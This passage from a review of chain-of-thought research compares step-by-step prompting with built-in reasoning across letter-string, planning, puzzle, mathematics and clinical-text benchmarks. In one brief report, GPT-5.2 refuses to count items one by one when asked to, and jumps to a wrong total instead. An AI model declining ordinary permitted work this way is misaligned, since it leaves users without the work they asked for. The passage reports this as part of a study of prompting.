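| Three and five steps | Chain | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

After training on three-step problems only, the model with chains solved 79.3% of the nine-step problems, compared with 5.1% for direct answering. Chains also helped with new combinations in another experiment, where the model saw one operation only in single-step problems and then had to use it within longer sequences. When that operation was reversal, accuracy on nine-step problems was 87.1% with chains and 5.5% without. When it was duplication, which gave the lowest score with chains, the figures were 66.7% and 3.4%.

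The model trained on chains has some advantage in this comparison because its training data is more informative. A three-step example with a chain includes the result of every step, while one without a chain includes only the last result. This extra information is, however, part of what training on chains provides.

Accuracy with chains still fell on longer problems, and by more than a constant error rate per step would imply. The model trained on three steps solved 99.3% of three-step problems. If steps failed independently and at the same rate in nine-step problems, it would have solved 0.993³, or about 98%, of those. It solved 79.3%, so individual steps must have become less reliable in problems longer than those in training.

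These models handled changes in length that the models in Zhao and colleagues' study could not. Size cannot explain this, since Qwen3-4B is smaller than both of the models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned. One possible explanation is that the operations had abbreviated names such as "Rev", which a pretrained model can partly interpret. Another is that fine-tuning used thousands of examples instead of millions. I give most weight to a third difference: the training problems varied enough that a model had to use the operation names to solve them. But nobody has changed these features one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

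Accuracy also depended on what the chain recorded. In the main experiments, each step included the current string and the operations still to be done. When Liang and colleagues left this information out, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

Liang and colleagues' theory treats training more carefully than the theorem in the "mirage" paper. If every step in a chain is right, the answer is right, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step. They use this to bound the error on a long problem by a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps. To account for the training sample, they add a term proportional to √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples for each kind of step. With n fixed, nine times as many steps only triple this term, because one model learns from the examples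 for all the steps. The bound holds for every model that training could select, which closes the gap left by Hoeffding's inequality.

The bound assumes that each step of the new problem resembles steps from training. If the steps differ, the bound has to include an extra term for each one.

Other controlled experiments also show that training on chains can help with unfamiliar problems. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025), models trained with chains learned to combine two known relations faster than models trained without them, and did better on both familiar and unfamiliar combinations. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. After training on problems of at most four steps, a transformer also solved problems of up to eleven.

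### Advice to developers

Zhao and colleagues' advice to practitioners is mostly sound, although their experiments support some of it better than the rest. They warn against treating chain-of-thought prompting as a "plug-and-play" module, especially in medicine, finance and law. They argue that fluent but faulty reasoning can be more harmful than an obviously wrong answer, so experts should check the output. This concern may be right, but the experiments did not test it because they had no human readers.

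They also recommend testing systems on unfamiliar tasks, lengths and formats, because ordinary test sets often resemble the training data. Their results support this well, since a developer who tested the letter-string model only on familiar pairs of operations would have seen a score of 100% and had no warning that it failed on new ones.

Finally, they advise developers not to rely on fine-tuning to fix one failure after another. This advice is reasonable if each round adds only the cases that just failed, but Liang and colleagues' results show that well-chosen training examples can also improve performance on problems the examples do not cover.

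### Worked examples for stacking blocks

Most developers write prompts rather than train models, so experiments with worked examples in the prompt are closer to their situation. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested how closely those examples have to resemble the problem. They used Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which the model lists the moves that rearrange blocks into a required order.

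In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The examples in the prompt showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems had between three and 20. Software checked whether each plan worked. These are the results on 261 problems:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
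|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples of varied block problems, without steps | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Worked examples that justify each move | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Worked examples of a method for any block problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Worked examples of building one stack | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

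A general request to reason step by step added less than two points for any model. Worked examples helped much more, but only when they showed a usable method. Examples that only explained why each move was allowed did little for GPT-4 and made the other two models less accurate than when they answered directly without examples.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the narrowest examples gave a large improvement, but their own figures are less clear-cut. The method for any block problem, which takes all the stacks apart and then builds the required ones, brought GPT-4 to 51.3% accuracy and worked better than the narrow examples for Claude 3 Opus. The stronger finding is that, with every prompt, accuracy fell as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the same method still applied.

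The researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo on three other tasks that they could make longer. The first was to track whether a coin is heads up after a series of people flip it or leave it alone. The second was to join the last letters of the words in a list, as in the 2022 experiments. The third was to simplify arithmetic expressions made of single-digit numbers. The table shows average accuracy over all lengths.

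| Task | Direct answering | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Last letters | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Arithmetic | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |

Chain-of-thought prompting was much better than direct answering on average in all three tests. With worked examples, performance on coin flips also held up well on longer problems. Accuracy was perfect for up to four flips and fell below 90% only at 31. In the other two tests, the advantage shrank quickly as problems grew longer. For long lists of words, accuracy fell to the level of direct answering, though the answers still tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. A developer who measured the gain on short inputs would therefore overestimate it for long ones.

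Stechly and colleagues take this as evidence that models copy the form of the examples without learning the procedure. Results from worked examples with incorrect reasoning support their view to some extent. With these, the model scored 96.8% on coin flips and 48.2% on last letters, almost as well as with correct examples. But it did about as well on both tasks with the plain request for steps and no examples. The model may already have known the procedure and needed only a prompt to write it out.

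They also argue that the failures in arithmetic do not come from errors accumulating over many steps. Every model they tested correctly solved all 118 single-digit calculations that have a single-digit result. However, this does not rule out accumulating errors, because a step in a long expression also requires the model to find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression, and it could make mistakes in either.

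*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports similar behaviour in other leading models of the time. When given chain-of-thought examples for planning problems, these models wrote answers in the same style but often failed to reach a correct plan. On Blocksworld, they had trouble keeping track of where the blocks were.

### Later models on planning problems

Newer models do far better on much harder versions of the puzzle. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, some of which need plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and GPT-4.1 solved three. GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34, while the best of three conventional planning programs solved 29. The two worked examples in the prompt came from other kinds of planning problem, so these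 models did not need examples that closely resembled the task.

To test whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the problems with random strings. Out of 360 planning problems of eight kinds, the number solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, and from 157 to 93 for the older DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld from its structure despite the random names, so training on similar puzzles may have helped it there. But on the four kinds of problem that it never recognised, it lost only seven of its 141 solved problems, a much smaller loss than the letter-string experiments would suggest.

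The newer models still become unreliable when problems are large enough. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems of increasing size and the same problems disguised as abstract graphs. The model found the shortest possible plans for some problems that required ordering more than 100 blocks. On the disguised version, it failed occasionally from around 90 blocks and consistently above 150. Bohnet and colleagues describe its successful plans as optimal, but they also report that it solved about 58% of the problems in this series and only 21% with the shortest plan. Many of its valid plans must therefore have been longer than necessary.

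Results also differ between models and test conditions. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports averages of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash and 76.6% for GPT-5-mini on a set of easier planning benchmarks that includes a disguised Blocksworld. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested an agent built on OpenAI's o3 that had to carry out its plans in a simulated environment. The agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of the solvable scenarios.

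Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training on problems that require reasoning. None of these later studies compared a model's plans with those it produces when answering directly, so they do not show how much of the improvement depends on writing out the steps.

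## Models that already reason before answering

The models that did best on the planning problems were reasoning models, which write a chain of thought without being asked. A developer using such a model can choose whether to include "think step by step" in the prompt. Many of these models also let the developer switch the reasoning off or choose how much of it the model does. The term "chain of thought" covers experiments on both choices, but a benefit from the reasoning setting does not show that the prompt wording adds anything.

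A step-by-step instruction can still change what a reasoning model does. It can make the model reason for longer, or write a second set of steps in its visible reply after it has finished reasoning. It can also impose a format. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that this may hinder models trained for mathematics, which already write coherent solutions without it.

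### The same question 25 times

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested the instruction to think step by step on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They used five non-reasoning models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and three reasoning models (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt told it to answer directly without explanation, the second told it to think step by step, and the third gave neither instruction and dropped the answer format that the other two required.

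The researchers collected 25 answers per question. Besides average accuracy, they counted the questions a model got right in every run, in at least 90% of runs (23 of 25) and in at least 51% of runs (13 of 25). These measures can move in opposite directions. If one question goes from 5 right answers to 15 and another from 25 to 24, the average rises, but the number of questions the model always gets right falls by one. The strictest count is also very sensitive to rare mistakes. A model that gets a question wrong 2% of the time has only a 60% chance of answering it correctly in all 25 runs.

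Non-reasoning models generally had higher average accuracy when told to "think step by step" than when answering directly. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the share of questions answered correctly in all 25 runs rose significantly only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 10.1 points (20 questions). It did not change significantly for GPT-4o, and it fell for the other three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points (34 questions), and Gemini 2.0 Flash, despite its having the largest gain in average accuracy.

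This kind of decline matters when many users ask a system the same question, because some will now get a wrong answer where the model used to be reliable. The strictest count may exaggerate the problem, however, because a single run with an unreadable answer is enough for a question to count as failed.

The reasoning models changed much less. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the threshold counts did not change significantly. The exceptions were o4-mini, which gained 11 questions at the 51% threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost 14 at the 90% threshold and 26 at the strictest. The instruction added about 10 to 20 seconds to each request (20% to 80%), compared with 5 to 15 seconds (35% to 600%) for ordinary models.

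The "direct" prompt stops an ordinary model from writing steps, but it does not switch off a reasoning model's built-in reasoning. Reasoning models therefore reason under both prompts, so the small differences in their results do not measure the effect of reasoning itself. The larger gains for ordinary models partly reflect the harm of forbidding steps, as in the experiments of Sprague and colleagues. Meincke and colleagues found that asking for steps had little effect on models that write them by default.

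### The instruction in newer models

All eight of those models now have successors. The closest thing to a repeat with a much newer model is in *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems whose state changes over time. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a random quarter of its problems, using two prompts that differed only in the chain-of-thought instruction. It ran both prompts with reasoning set to medium and again with reasoning switched off.

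The step-by-step instruction made no significant difference to overall accuracy, whether reasoning was on or off. Switching reasoning off lowered accuracy substantially, and adding the instruction did not make up for the loss. This is the clearest case for treating the reasoning setting and the prompt wording as separate choices. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it leaves open whether the instruction still makes answers more variable.

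On other tasks, the instruction can recover some of the accuracy a model loses when its reasoning is off. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 with its reasoning off on three problems that require more work as the input grows. Asking for steps greatly improved accuracy on two of them, searching for matching items and finding whether a path connects two points in a network. Limiting the chain to 50 or 100 words removed part of the gain. The instruction did not help on the third problem, deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list. GPT-5.2 often failed to follow it there, either refusing to count item by item or jumping straight to a wrong total.

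Non-reasoning models from 2025 still benefited from being told to reason step by step. *QuantumBench* (2025) added the instruction to questions on quantum science for ten such models, and some of the strongest, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Max, gained the most. Many weaker models improved only slightly. As in 2022, the benefit seems to depend on the model being able to carry out the steps.

Results for programming are mixed. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026) tested 16 models on quantum programming exercises. On average, they solved 55.4% with a plain prompt, 56.3% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 57.8% with a prompt containing five examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro did 4.0 points better with the chain-of-thought prompt than with its best other prompt, while GPT-5.5 did 3.7 points worse. This comparison is biased against the chain-of-thought prompt, because the best of several other scores will partly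 reflect luck. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), GPT-5-mini's score on a set of coding problems fell from 55.2% to 49.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper suggests that the request duplicates planning the model already does, which is plausible, but it doesn't test this explanation.

Some evidence suggests that chain-of-thought prompts still help models that already reason. In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, o3-mini averaged 27.8% on difficult medical questions with a bare prompt and 32.7% with a chain-of-thought prompt. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains from tests of seven small open reasoning models on six sets of mathematics problems. Asking for steps, with or without worked examples, raised accuracy in 72% of cases. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained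 to reason like its R1 model rose from 42.3% to 75.6% on MATH when the researchers added "Let's think step by step".

The low starting point suggests that something was wrong with the model's own reasoning. Kurtulush measured 87.3% on the same benchmark for Qwen 32B, an ordinary model of the same size, with chain-of-thought prompting. Ge and colleagues report that, with a bare prompt, many responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On a set of harder competition questions, by contrast, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 remarks such as "Wait" per question, which suggests it was stuck in a loop. Worked examples reduced that average to fewer than three and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 43.3%.

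The instruction therefore seems to have repaired malfunctioning reasoning. This finding is useful to anyone who runs a small open model, but it is weak evidence about models whose reasoning works. The instruction was also unreliable. On the same 30 competition questions, the eight-billion-parameter model got 11 right with a bare prompt and only one with "Let's think step by step".

### Turning reasoning on and off

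The effect of changing the reasoning setting instead of the prompt's wording again depends on how many of the task's steps build on earlier ones. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) compared "Think" and "Instruct" versions of open models on tracking a changing state and recalling items from the prompt. The Think versions did consistently better, often by a wide margin. By contrast, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) asked models to predict how particular people would answer survey questions. Reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2 points and made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower, although the predictions correlated somewhat better with people's answers.

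Thinking models do better on longer problems partly because they repair mistakes. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary models when the chain contained a detectable failure. But on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions the paper describes as mostly pattern recognition, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall.

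Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, found a case where reasoning did harm. They tested open models on small operations with letters, such as counting characters or measuring how many edits turn one word into another. Two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, ran with reasoning on and off. On four of the easier tasks, the setting made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. Qwen3.6-27B gave these results when it had to decide whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions:

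| Solved examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The published statistics imply that, with four examples, 55 answers went from right to wrong when reasoning was on and only two went from wrong to right. In nearly all the new mistakes, the model rejected a real palindrome. It recognised 91% of real palindromes with reasoning off and 77% with reasoning on.

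Reasoning helped when the prompt had no examples, so the drop from 95.2% to 88.6% does not show that reasoning makes this model bad at palindromes. With the best prompt for each setting, the model scores 95.5% with reasoning and 95.2% without it. The examples gave only answers, so they may have led the model to cut its checking short. They may also have interfered in the way Zheng and colleagues observed for patterns learned from examples. In either case, a prompt that worked well with reasoning off did worse with reasoning on. For palindromes, a line of ordinary code is the better tool, as Larni and colleagues recommend for some of their harder tasks.

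Switching a model's reasoning off may not remove it completely. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with both settings still produce longer outputs in non-thinking mode than an ordinary model does, with some phrases typical of reasoning. Comparing the two settings may therefore understate what reasoning contributes. Separately trained models can be compared instead, but their training may differ in ways other than reasoning.

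### Accuracy without added robustness

Built-in reasoning can raise accuracy without making a model more robust. *MemoReason* (2026) asked questions about texts containing real facts and about fictitious counterparts, where remembering the facts doesn't help. The Think version of the open model OLMo-3-7B beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on the factual questions and 12.6 on the fictitious ones, so the gap between the two kinds of question grew by 2.4 points. *MemoReason* concludes that accuracy rises while robustness does not. That is a fair description of the gap, but a user with a fictitious text would still be much better off with the Think version.

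The same paper tested another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Accuracy on fictitious texts rose by 2.3 points from low to medium, then fell by 1.6 from medium to high. The gap between factual and fictitious texts stayed between 3.1 and 4.4 points. Reasoning also did not correct an error in judging sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B gave numbers with no sound basis about as much weight as plausible ones, with reasoning on or off.

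By contrast, in the tests that put meaningless text before a question, even low reasoning effort made answers much more stable. Reasoning may protect against distraction when the task is to calculate, but fail to correct a mistaken judgement about evidence because the chain starts from the same error and builds on it.

Reasoning step by step can also make models worse at following instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested whether responses met requirements such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with simple requirements, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions that are more complicated. Asking models to reason step by step lowered scores for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B's score on IFEval fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

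Most of the paper concerns this change of wording, not built-in reasoning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it tested both:

| Condition | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| No request for steps, reasoning off | 90.6% | 69.8% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 90.2% | 67.0% |
| Built-in reasoning | 90.2% | 69.0% |

Built-in reasoning lowered scores by 0.4 and 0.8 points, differences too small to show that it does harm, though Li and colleagues describe the losses as consistent. The chain-of-thought prompt lowered scores on ComplexBench more than built-in reasoning did, possibly because training taught the model to keep its reasoning separate from its reply and the prompt alone did not.

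The outputs showed why some models lost more. These models sometimes planned the content carefully but then broke the word limit, or added a helpful explanation to a reply that was supposed to contain only a quotation. Reasoning step by step did help with some requirements, such as producing valid JSON (a format for passing data between programs) or using a rare letter a set number of times.

The researchers also trained a classifier to decide which instructions needed steps. This brought Llama 3 8B back up to 69.7% on IFEval, still below its score when it wasn't asked for steps. On ComplexBench, using the classifier was sometimes slightly better than never asking for steps, by 1.0 point for Llama 3.1 70B. For simple requirements like those in IFEval, not asking for steps was usually easier and better.

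### When the reasoning runs longer

Reasoning can vary in length as well as being on or off, and a longer chain can be worse than a shorter one. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. In one task, the model has to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. Another version includes pieces of program code instead.

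The researchers varied the length of the chain of thought in two ways. In the controlled version, the prompt set a budget and used phrases such as "think harder". This is evidence that wording can lengthen a reasoning model's chain. In the natural version, the model answered each question five times with no stated budget, and the researchers ranked its answers from shortest to longest.

Claude Opus 4 answered the fruit questions almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, in both versions. With program code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements, but only in the natural version. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the statements about probabilities, and in the controlled version with program code it improved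 with longer reasoning.

When a model answers the same question five times, the longest answer may be long because the model got confused, in which case the length did not cause the error. This could explain DeepSeek-R1's fall of 40 points, since it did not appear when the prompt set the length. The results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers controlled the budget.

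Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic problems, including a set with irrelevant sentences added, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning grew longer. When models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to rely on plausible but unhelpful facts about the students, but adding examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

The harm is smaller and comes later on ordinary problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked how answers changed as the reasoning budget increased. At first, far more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but this reversed beyond about 7,000 tokens. The easiest problems reached that point at about 2,000 tokens and the hardest at about 8,000. For a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the developer would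 also have paid for a third more tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not help on questions that mainly require knowledge.

### Puzzles that outgrow the model

A dispute in 2025 concerned what happens when the problem, rather than the chain of thought, gets much longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on four puzzles that can be made larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

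Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning gave an advantage on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model scored close to zero. Near the size where their scores collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers took these results as a sign of fundamental limits on reasoning.

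Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments had not separated reasoning from the ability to write very long answers. The models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models succeeded, though in too few trials for a firm estimate. Lawsen also pointed out that the larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, yet the models had scored zero for not solving them. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and a boat for three people is too small for six or more pairs.

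The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes in question in a revised version. They note that the models already did badly with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about length explains less. By Lawsen's own corrected calculation, a 64,000-token limit allows 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before any limit.

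*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Hanoi, the model still began to fail at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, which kept every answer short. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it did much better than the earlier models. It easily solved the puzzle with three pairs, and also solved it with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles.

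Accuracy can fall sharply on long puzzles without a sudden loss of ability. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, the simple formula for accumulating errors gives it a 73% chance of solving the puzzle with five disks and an 8% chance with eight. The tested models were nearly perfect with five disks, so their per-move error rate must have risen on larger puzzles, as it did in other long tasks. The models also did no better when given a method, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the moves rather than finding a plan.

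The particular limits have since moved a long way, as the later Blocksworld results show, though large enough problems still defeat the newer models.

### New mathematics

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that reasoning models can solve new problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version and solved its one remaining problem that no AI had solved before.

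In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Retraction Watch, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

These results show that written reasoning can succeed on new problems. A model cannot copy the solution to an open problem from its training data, and a long proof fails if one necessary step is wrong. The October model must have combined known methods in ways nobody had written down, unlike the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained on letter strings. Broad training and reinforcement learning evidently made a large difference.

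These results do not show that an instruction in the prompt supplies this ability. Nobody reported how the same models performed with and without "think step by step". Developers already had that instruction in 2022, but the models and their training have changed since then. If reports that GPT-6 Astra passes text through the same layers several times are right, its written steps may not account for all of its reasoning.

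Success on new mathematics is also different from robustness in a deployed system. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or advanced roughly one in eleven. That is an extraordinary result for open problems, where a failed attempt does little harm and experts or software can check a proof before anyone relies on it. A system that answers customers usually has to send its first attempt, often unchecked.

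## Tests on clinical and legal text

Tests on real clinical notes and contracts come closer to deployment than exam questions do. Much of the work a hospital or law firm might give a language model involves such documents, typically extracting diagnoses from notes or checking whether a contract contains a certain obligation. A medical exam question states the necessary facts in full sentences and has one correct option, but a doctor's note may shorten platelet count to "plt", mix old illnesses with current ones, and list the relevant result among dozens of others.

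In these tests, researchers run each model over a fixed set of documents with known answers, usually with a prompt that nobody has tuned, rather than observing systems in use. A deployed system may reject a badly formatted answer and try again, or pass doubtful cases to a person. It will also receive documents unlike those in any test set. A benchmark score does not show whether a wrong answer reached a patient or a client.

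### Ninety-five models on clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks included classifying notes, extracting facts, assigning codes, answering questions and summarising. The study compared a prompt that asked for only the answer, in a set format, with one that told the model to work step by step and give a detailed analysis before the answer.

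With chain-of-thought prompting, 82 of the 95 models did worse. The average score across all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 44.8 to 43.3 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 44.2 to 40.7 for GPT-4o. Ten of the 13 models that improved gained less than a point.

Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models lose less when asked to reason step by step. They sorted the models into five groups by direct-answering score and averaged the losses in each group as a percentage of those scores. The last column below gives the losses in points, calculated from their results for each model.

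| Group of models | Loss as a share of the score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Second | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Third | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Weakest fifth | 9.9% | 1.9 |

Measured in points, the first four groups lost almost the same amount and the weakest group lost the least. Weaker models lost a larger share of their scores mainly because they started from lower scores. Results also varied widely within groups. In the weakest group, BioMistral-7B lost 46.9% of its score, while the smallest Qwen3 model gained 9.1% with its built-in reasoning turned off.

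Losses also grew with chain length. For four models, Wu and colleagues sorted the answers to each task into ten equal groups by chain length and compared both prompts on the same items. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% with the shortest chains to 15% with the longest. For MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%. Using the same items partly controls for difficulty, since a note that is hard with both prompts lowers both scores. But the researchers did not set the chain lengths, so misunderstanding the note may have caused both the long chain and the wrong answer.

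### Other explanations for the losses

Many of the 95 models are reasoning models, so for them the comparison tests only the effect of asking for steps. Wu and colleagues ran several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning on and off, so the effect of reasoning can be separated from that of the prompt. Each cell gives the score with direct answering, then with chain-of-thought prompting.

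| Qwen3 model | Built-in reasoning off | Built-in reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.9 to 33.3 | 40.0 to 37.1 |
| 14B | 36.8 to 34.6 | 40.2 to 37.1 |
| 30B-A3B | 36.2 to 36.9 | 40.9 to 39.4 |
| 32B | 39.3 to 32.8 | 41.0 to 34.5 |
| 235B | 39.2 to 38.0 | 41.6 to 40.1 |

With the direct prompt, switching on built-in reasoning raised every model's score by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Adding the request for steps lowered the score in nine of the ten cases. So reasoning before the answer helped these models with clinical text, and the harm came from asking for written steps in the reply. The 32B model lost about 6.5 points in both settings, far more than the others. A problem with its output format would explain this larger loss better than a failure of medical reasoning.

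Such problems can easily affect the scores. In the extraction tasks, a model gets credit for an item only if it also extracts every detail attached to it. If a task asks for each drug with its dose, for example, the right drug without the dose earns nothing. For question answering and summaries, the software counts the words and word sequences that the answer shares with a reference text. A model that writes "myocardial infarction" where the reference has "heart attack" loses points for a correct answer. Asking for steps may change the length or wording of the final answer, and this kind of scoring would count the change as a loss of accuracy.

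Strict output formats can cause strong models to make errors even when the prompt doesn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, a study of notes on lung disease, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The study suggests that the newer models' training may conflict with strict output rules.

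Some answers in the 95-model comparison were invalid. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time with chain-of-thought prompting, which implies that others did not meet that threshold. The main scores do not distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a response that the software could not use.

To check whether the result depended on the wording of the prompts, the researchers wrote four more pairs and ran them on four strong open models. One new version asked the model to reason "like a clinical expert". All four models did worse with chain-of-thought prompting under every wording, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing. The wording did affect the size of the loss, which for Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 points with one pair and 3.3 with another. The check does not show whether the scoring affected the result,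 since all the versions used the same tasks and metrics.

Some of the harm is probably real. Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for errors in chains from three difficult tasks, including diagnosis and predicting whether a patient would die. A clinician who reviewed a sample of 200 confirmed at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged. In some chains, the model had treated a past illness as a current one. Unsupported or false claims appeared in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains, 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Yet GPT-4o lost more points than the other two on the full set of tasks. MeLLaMA-70B's loss is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because o3 marked 96.8% of its chains as incomplete.

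### Counting spoiled and rescued answers

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the four-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model scored 47.6% with direct answering and 41.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Sadanandan and Behzadan published the number of flips in each direction.

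| | Right with the chain | Wrong with the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Right with direct answering | 1,511 | 750 |
| Wrong with direct answering | 512 | 1,410 |

The chain spoiled 750 right answers and rescued 512 wrong ones. The statistic for McNemar's test is the square of the difference between these two numbers, divided by their sum:

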